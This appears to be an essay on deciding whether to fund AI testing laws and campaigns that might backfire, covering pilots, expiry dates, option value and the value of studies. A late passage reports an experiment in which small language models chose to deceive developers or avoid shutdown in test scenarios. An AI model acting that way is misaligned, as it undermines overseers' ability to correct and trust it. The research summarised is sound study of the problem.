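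Congress would also need evidence that something was wrong with the programme. The bill requires the department to recommend a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and to update it every year. The department has up to 90 days to set up the programme, so the first plan might rest on about nine months of testing. The plan must cover the test findings about AI systems and the standards, licences and monitoring that should follow. It doesn't have to cover whether the programme itself has done harm, although the department could include that under "lessons learned". To detect false assurance, somebody would have to find out what companies and officials did after a reassuring test result and what they would have done without one.

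The plan for a permanent framework also makes it doubtful that the programme would be temporary. In Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a critic predicts that it "would be certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". A supporter, in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), welcomes the bill partly because it creates an institutional foundation for governing AI. Neither treats the programme as an experiment that will simply stop, though two people's expectations about one bill don't show how often temporary programmes outlast their planned end.

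A proposal can also lose its expiry dates while moving through Congress. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have ended its transparency and audit requirements after three years, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes yearly audits but mentions an expiry date only for emergency orders.

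If there is a 50% chance that the pilot becomes permanent whatever the review finds, d falls to 0.35 and f to 0.05. At p = 0.4, the pilot is worth 14.4 points, about a quarter less than before. Permanence also protects good pilots from mistaken cancellation, which offsets part of the loss.

Those mistakes are the main drawback of an expiry date. A law that needs a new vote can fail because of an unrelated dispute. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. According to a news report on ArcaMax, political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up the act's long-term renewal.

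Expiry dates may also weaken a law while it is in force. According to Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, firms that can't recover the cost of an investment are especially sensitive to risk, so stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. AI companies might likewise put less money into testing laboratories if they expect a testing requirement to lapse.

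The alternative is a review clause, which leaves the law in force unless legislators change it. Illinois has one in the AI law its governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this law is the first in the US to require independent audits of large AI developers, and that the audits begin in 2028. Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a state agency must report every year from January 2029 on safety incidents and on "recommended updates to this Act, if any", but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

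An expiry date makes both bad and good laws more likely to end, so whether it is better than a review clause depends on p. Suppose that 90% of bad laws and 40% of good ones end at the review under an expiry date, compared with 30% and 5% under a review clause. For a full-scale law with t = 0.2, the expiry date then gives 68 − 96p points and the review clause 96 − 172p, so the expiry date is better if p is above about 0.37. At p = 0.4 it leads slightly, by 29.6 points to 27.2, while at p = 0.25 the review clause leads by 53 to 44.

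### Who gets to use the option

In the cases so far, the person who learns from the pilot has wanted the same things as the funder. Karnofsky doubts that this holds for governments. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested developing policies that could either centralise or spread out control over AI, so that people could choose once they knew which was more dangerous. Karnofsky answered that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company or nonprofit that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but someone who gives a government an option doesn't know who will be in power when it chooses, or what they will want.

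The irreversibility effect depends on option value never being negative, which holds when the owner who waits also makes the later decision. Suppose instead that the land passes to someone who would build only if the funder would consider building harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × −40, or −20 points, so building now for 15 points is much better. If the chance that the next owner shares the funder's aims is w, waiting is worth 30w − 20(1 − w), which is more than 15 only if w is above 70%.

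The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows what such an option might contain. The Secretary of Energy could demand a system's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The programme would also propose ways to deal with artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Someone who trusts one administration with those powers and proposals might be horrified to see the next one use them.

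But a permanent law gives future governments the same powers for longer, so Karnofsky's objection doesn't favour it over a pilot. The objection mainly weakens the claim that a pilot is safe compared with doing nothing. It is also a reason to be careful about what a review can change, because a hostile successor has less scope to misuse a power to end a programme than a power to redesign it.

The FRONTIER Act tries to set such limits on its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Renewing an order would require a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. These limits would constrain a careless or hostile official, but also a well-meaning one who was right about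 a danger and couldn't yet prove it.

### When doing nothing can't be undone

In the land example, an owner who waits can still build later, but waiting is worth less if a rival might buy the land in the meantime. If v is the chance that building remains possible, waiting is worth 30v, and the owner should build now when v is below one half.

AI policy has several versions of this problem. Legislators may be willing to pass a testing law only for a year or two after a frightening incident, and a weak pilot might use up that chance. A company could release a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. In the worst case, an untested AI system causes a catastrophe that a stronger law would have prevented, leaving no later decision to improve.

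Pollution control raises the same issue. A government can lift restrictions if it later finds they weren't worthwhile, but if it does nothing and an ecosystem collapses, it can't bring the ecosystem back. The irreversibility effect then favours acting early. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. So the same decision can involve irreversibility that favours acting early and irreversibility that favours waiting.

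A supporter of the permanent testing law could therefore cite Arrow and Fisher in its favor, since Congress can repeal a law but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This argument is correct but incomplete. An opponent could reply that the law might itself cause an irreversible catastrophe if officials clear a dangerous model because it passed the tests. The comparison depends on how lasting the effects are on each side, which is hard to infer from a law being called "permanent."

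Neither side should add a bonus for reversibility to an estimate that already includes these effects. If the law's main benefit is preventing a catastrophe, the 100 points already include it. The loss from holding back is also included, as the 54 of those points that the pilot loses when the law would have helped. If more of the benefit comes from the next two years than from later ones, the pilot that grows after its review loses more than the 18 points in the example, because it is still small during those two years.

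### Saving money and building capacity

A funder might avoid laws and keep the money, or spend it to put future decision-makers in a better position, which is often called capacity-building. The reasoning is that those people will know more, so the funder should increase their resources and let them choose. If the funder's own organisation holds the money, Karnofsky's worry about governments has much less force.

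DiGiovanni replies that these options have side effects too, and that nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. Some kinds of capacity-building, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, are highly visible. For example, early publicity about the dangers of AI played a part in the founding of the leading AI companies. Similarly, helping the United States win a race for advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy but make it more likely that someone builds an AI system with the wrong goals.

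Quieter options include saving money, or doing research and sharing it with only a few people. If a funder saves, others might do the same and miss an urgent project that would have done a lot of good. Private research might change which ideas the funder thinks of later, and lead them to try something worse than they otherwise would have. DiGiovanni expects these examples to look like nitpicking, but thinks they look that way only because people focus too much on the consequences they intend.

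How much this matters again depends on the time horizon. A funder who counts only the next twenty years can make a reasonable guess at the damage. If saving the campaign's money creates a 5% chance that someone else holds back from a project worth 30 points, the expected loss is 1.5 points, which is small compared with the harm a bad testing law could do. For a funder who counts all future effects, DiGiovanni's unawareness argument implies that no such guess covers enough of the consequences, and so saving the money is no more clearly beneficial than the law.

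Some people suggest accepting the risk of harm now while strengthening the people who might repair it later. DiGiovanni objects that this fails if the damage has become irreversible by the time they know what to do. It also fails if the people the funder has strengthened turn out not to share the funder's values. A funder relying on later repair should be able to name the harm, the people who would notice it, and what they could still do about it.

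## Paying to learn the sign first

If a testing law does harm, a pilot will show this only after some of the harm has happened. A funder can also pay for a study before backing the campaign, but the study is worth the money only if its result might change the funder's decision.

### What certainty would be worth

Suppose the funder could find out for certain, at no cost and without delay, whether the campaign would help or do harm. They would fund it only if it helped, which is worth (1 − p)G on average. Without that knowledge, they can fund it and get (1 − p)G − pH, or decline and get 0. The gain over the better of these two choices is the value of perfect information about the sign:

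value of perfect information = the smaller of pH and (1 − p)G

Learning the sign first gains a funder pH, the expected harm avoided, if they would have backed the campaign, or (1 − p)G, the expected benefit they would have missed, if they would have declined. With G and H both at 100 points, knowing the sign is worth 10 points at p = 0.1, 40 at p = 0.4, 50 at p = 0.5 and 20 at p = 0.8. Its value rises with the base rate up to the break-even probability, 1/(1 + k), then falls as the case for rejecting the project without studying it gets stronger.

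*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel 2008) shows that the same peak appears when a project's value follows a normal distribution. In its example, an oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, which implies a 31% chance of a loss. Perfect information is worth $3.96 million. The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million, and the survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. By Bickel's formula, a company that cares only about expected profit would gain about $0.8 million from the survey, which is less than half its price and about a fifth of the value of perfect information.

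Under the normal model used earlier, the testing campaign has a 38% chance of harm, but the average loss when it backfires is only about 22 points, so perfect information is worth 8 points, not 40. To judge how much to spend on a study, a funder therefore needs to estimate the size of the loss as well as p.

The formula also helps a funder choose what to study. In the earlier breakdown of backfires at p = 0.4, false assurance had a 20% chance and a loss of 60 points, polarisation a 12% chance and a loss of 200, and displacement an 8% chance and a loss of 150. Knowing for certain whether polarisation would occur is worth 0.12 × 200, or 24 points, compared with 12 points each for false assurance and displacement. A funder who can afford only one study should probably look at polarisation, even though false assurance is more likely.

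Some large uncertainties are hardly worth resolving. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who must fix how an AI lab divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. In one version, the regulator's choice could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Learning whether safety research also advances capabilities removes that gap, but learning whether it is unproductive doesn't change the gap. This is because productivity barely affects which division is best, while a capability spillover changes which divisions are feasible. In this model the spillover reduces what the lab gives up to do safety work and does no harm, so the result doesn't help estimate p.

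### A study that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a study gives the right answer with probability a, whether the campaign helps or does harm, and that G = H. If the funder backs the campaign only after a favourable result, they gain G when the campaign helps and the study is right, and lose G when the campaign does harm and the study is wrong:

a(1 − p)G − (1 − a)pG = G(a − p)

The table compares this with the funder's best choice without a study, for a study that is right 70% of the time.

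| p | Best choice without a study | Fund only if the result is favourable | Value of the study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 (fund) | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 40 (fund) | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 (fund) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 (either) | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0 (decline) | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0 (decline) | −10 | 0 | 20 |

At p = 0.1, an unfavourable result raises the probability of harm only to 0.21, so the funder should back the campaign whatever the study finds. The study also can't change the decision at p = 0.8, because a favourable result lowers the probability only to 0.63 and the funder should still decline. In general, the study is useful only if p lies between 1 − a and a. Inside that range, its value is the value of perfect information minus G(1 − a). At p = 0.4, a study that is right 70% of the time is therefore worth only a quarter as much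 as perfect information.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient. In parts of rural Burkina Faso where malaria is common, a child's fever is enough to justify treatment if no test is available. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that testing makes sense only if the result might change the decision to treat. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out Pauker and Kassirer's general formulas, which allow for unequal stakes and for tests that make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

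Applied to a campaign with harm ratio k and a study that is equally accurate in both directions, the formulas make the study useful when p is between

(1 − a)/(1 − a + ak) and a/(a + (1 − a)k)

With a = 0.7, the range is 30% to 70% when k is 1, and about 5% to 21% when k is 9. A project that could do enormous harm can therefore be worth studying even if it will probably help. The favourable state trial left p at 0.25. Another study with a = 0.7 would then add nothing if k were 1, but would add 9 points if k were 1.8, as in the earlier breakdown of backfires.

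In medicine, the range of probabilities in which a test is useful can change greatly with the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues report one set of estimates for patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid test is useful if the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who is in more danger if doctors fail to treat the disease, the range for the same test is 0.08% to 23%.

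### Cost and delay

A study can fall inside the useful range and still cost more than it is worth. Suppose the money for the study would have done 2 points of good elsewhere, and waiting for the result reduces the campaign's benefit or harm by 10%. At p = 0.4, waiting for a favourable result is worth 0.9 × 30 − 2, or 25 points. Funding at once is worth 20, so the net gain is 5 points, half the study's original value. The study would have to be right more than 64% of the time to produce any net gain.

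Delay matters less to a funder who wouldn't otherwise go ahead. At p = 0.5, the same study has a net value of 16 points and would still be worth running if waiting reduced the campaign's effects by 80%. At p = 0.4, it stops being worthwhile once waiting reduces them by about 27%.

If the campaign has only a 30% chance of having any effect, the study's value shrinks in proportion but its cost stays the same, so the net gain at p = 0.4 falls from 5 points to 0.1. The study is worth more if the money has another use, because after an unfavourable result the money can be spent there instead. If it could produce 30 points in global health, the study is worth about 14 points at p = 0.4 before cost and delay, rather than 10.

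A study can also help a funder who can't choose between 0.30 and 0.55 for p. After cost and delay, acting on the result is worth 34 points if p is 0.30 and 11.5 if p is 0.55, compared with +40 and −10 for funding at once. The study is better than doing nothing throughout the range, and it is the best of the three options under the worst-case rule, provided the funder can trust the 70% figure.

### Designing a study that can reveal the sign

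That 70% depends on measuring something that would differ if the campaign did harm. The number of models that officials test is a poor choice, since a harmful law could produce as many tests as a helpful one. A study that measures only this is no better than a coin flip at identifying the sign, so a is 0.5 and the study has no value at any p.

A researcher could test for false assurance by giving officials files on imaginary AI models, each containing signs of a danger that the safety tests don't cover. Half the officials, chosen at random, would also see that the model had passed its tests. If a pass leads officials to overlook other dangers, that half will approve more of the models. The experiment would take weeks, so the funder could have the result before deciding. It would not test for polarisation, and officials might behave differently under a real law.

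The study's result also has to arrive before the decision is made. At Karnofsky's p of 0.49, a study would need to be right only slightly more than 51% of the time to have some value, but no study could check such long-run effects before a vote in Congress.

The study is also valuable only if someone acts on its result. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model includes this condition when valuing research, and gives a finding more value the more money it redirects. If there is only a 50% chance that the funder will follow the study, and they otherwise back the campaign anyway, the study's net value at p = 0.4 falls from 5 points to 0.5. The funder can reduce the risk of ignoring the result by writing down beforehand which result would make them withdraw. A study whose result applies to ten similar campaigns could be worth ten times as much, if all ten funders would act on it.

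### What recent evaluations could settle

New York City has required a kind of AI testing since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have them audited for bias every year and publish a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and analysed the 116 they found. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98%. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

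The law sets no pass mark, and many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a tool may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing data and found that tools could often fail this test. Early news coverage had nonetheless described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

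These conditions favor false assurance, but the audits can't show whether it occurred. We would need evidence on whether employers dropped other checks after a good audit, or on how hiring changed at covered employers compared with similar ones outside the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Weak enforcement is evidence that such a law may have no effect, but it is little help in estimating p.

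Evaluations of public campaigns can have the same gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the organisers of a talk and discussion at Harvard surveyed the audience before and after. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restrictions rose from 50% to 70%. The event was persuasive, but a campaign that later provoked a political backlash could produce the same survey result at first.

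Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one way such persuasion could backfire. Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. If so, people who read these warnings should worry less about present harms than people who don't. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and UK, some people read headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

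The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was nearly statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. A funder who had stopped after the second experiment might have rejected a harmless campaign.

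This design can show whether an effect is positive or negative, but only for what people say in a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that institutions might still shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For the testing campaign, the experiments are reassuring about voters, but not about legislators, who might pass a testing law and drop a stronger bill.

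Researchers have also tested whether writing about AI risk makes AI systems more dangerous. Language models learn from text that includes safety papers and stories about evil machines, and they might learn to behave as those texts describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned choice, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

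The apparent effect of publishing warnings reversed from harm to benefit later in the same experiment. After all the models went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe, the one that had seen extra documents about misalignment chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The extra documents made no difference on questions about topics they hadn't covered. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only late in the initial training, some of the harm survived the later training. The experiment shows that the effect is real in small models answering simple questions. It doesn't show whether safety writing makes a frontier model more dangerous, or whether that danger would outweigh the value of what people learn from the writing.

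### When the study itself does harm

Research into whether a project does harm can itself do harm, so it needs its own p. It may speed up AI capabilities, as Cotra expected better capability measurements to do. The experiment may also be dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do damage already during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

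The study of the testing campaign had a net value of 5 points at p = 0.4 and 16 at p = 0.5. The study stops being worthwhile when the chance that it does harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds its net value. The table shows the largest harm that the funder could accept.

| Chance that the study does harm | Largest acceptable harm at p = 0.4 | Largest acceptable harm at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
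| 1% | 500 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 100 | 320 |
| 20% | 25 | 80 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 40 |

A survey of officials should stay well within these limits, but a study that involves training a dangerous model might exceed them. At p = 0.4, a 1% chance of a disaster five times as large as the campaign's whole benefit is enough to cancel the study's value. Useful side effects, such as a better testing method, raise the limits.

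A study gives false assurance if it wrongly favours a harmful campaign. The funder's own loss from this is already included in a, so only the harm from other people relying on the result is extra. At p = 0.4 and a = 0.7, the chance of a wrong favourable result is 12%, and about 42 points of harm elsewhere from each such result would cancel the study's net value. Correct favourable results are more likely, at 42%, and may do good elsewhere. They offset the harm unless people take a favourable result as stronger evidence than it is.

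That mistake is easy to make in safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, even under conditions they didn't test. A study may therefore be good at recognising harmless projects but bad at catching harmful ones. Suppose it gives a favourable result for 90% of helpful campaigns but also for 60% of harmful ones. At p = 0.4, acting on it is still worth 30 points to the funder before cost and delay, the same as before. But the chance of a wrong favourable result, which could mislead others, has doubled to 24%. The study now stops being worthwhile if each such mistake does more than about 21 points of harm elsewhere, a lower limit than before.

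A cautious funder might want to investigate the study's own risks before running it. If the study has a 20% chance of doing 20 points of harm, its net value at p = 0.4 falls from 5 points to 1. Knowing for certain whether the harm would occur is worth 3 points, so a second study would have to be very cheap and accurate to be worthwhile. Making the first study safer, for instance by testing officials' reactions instead of building a dangerous model, will usually be a better use of the money.
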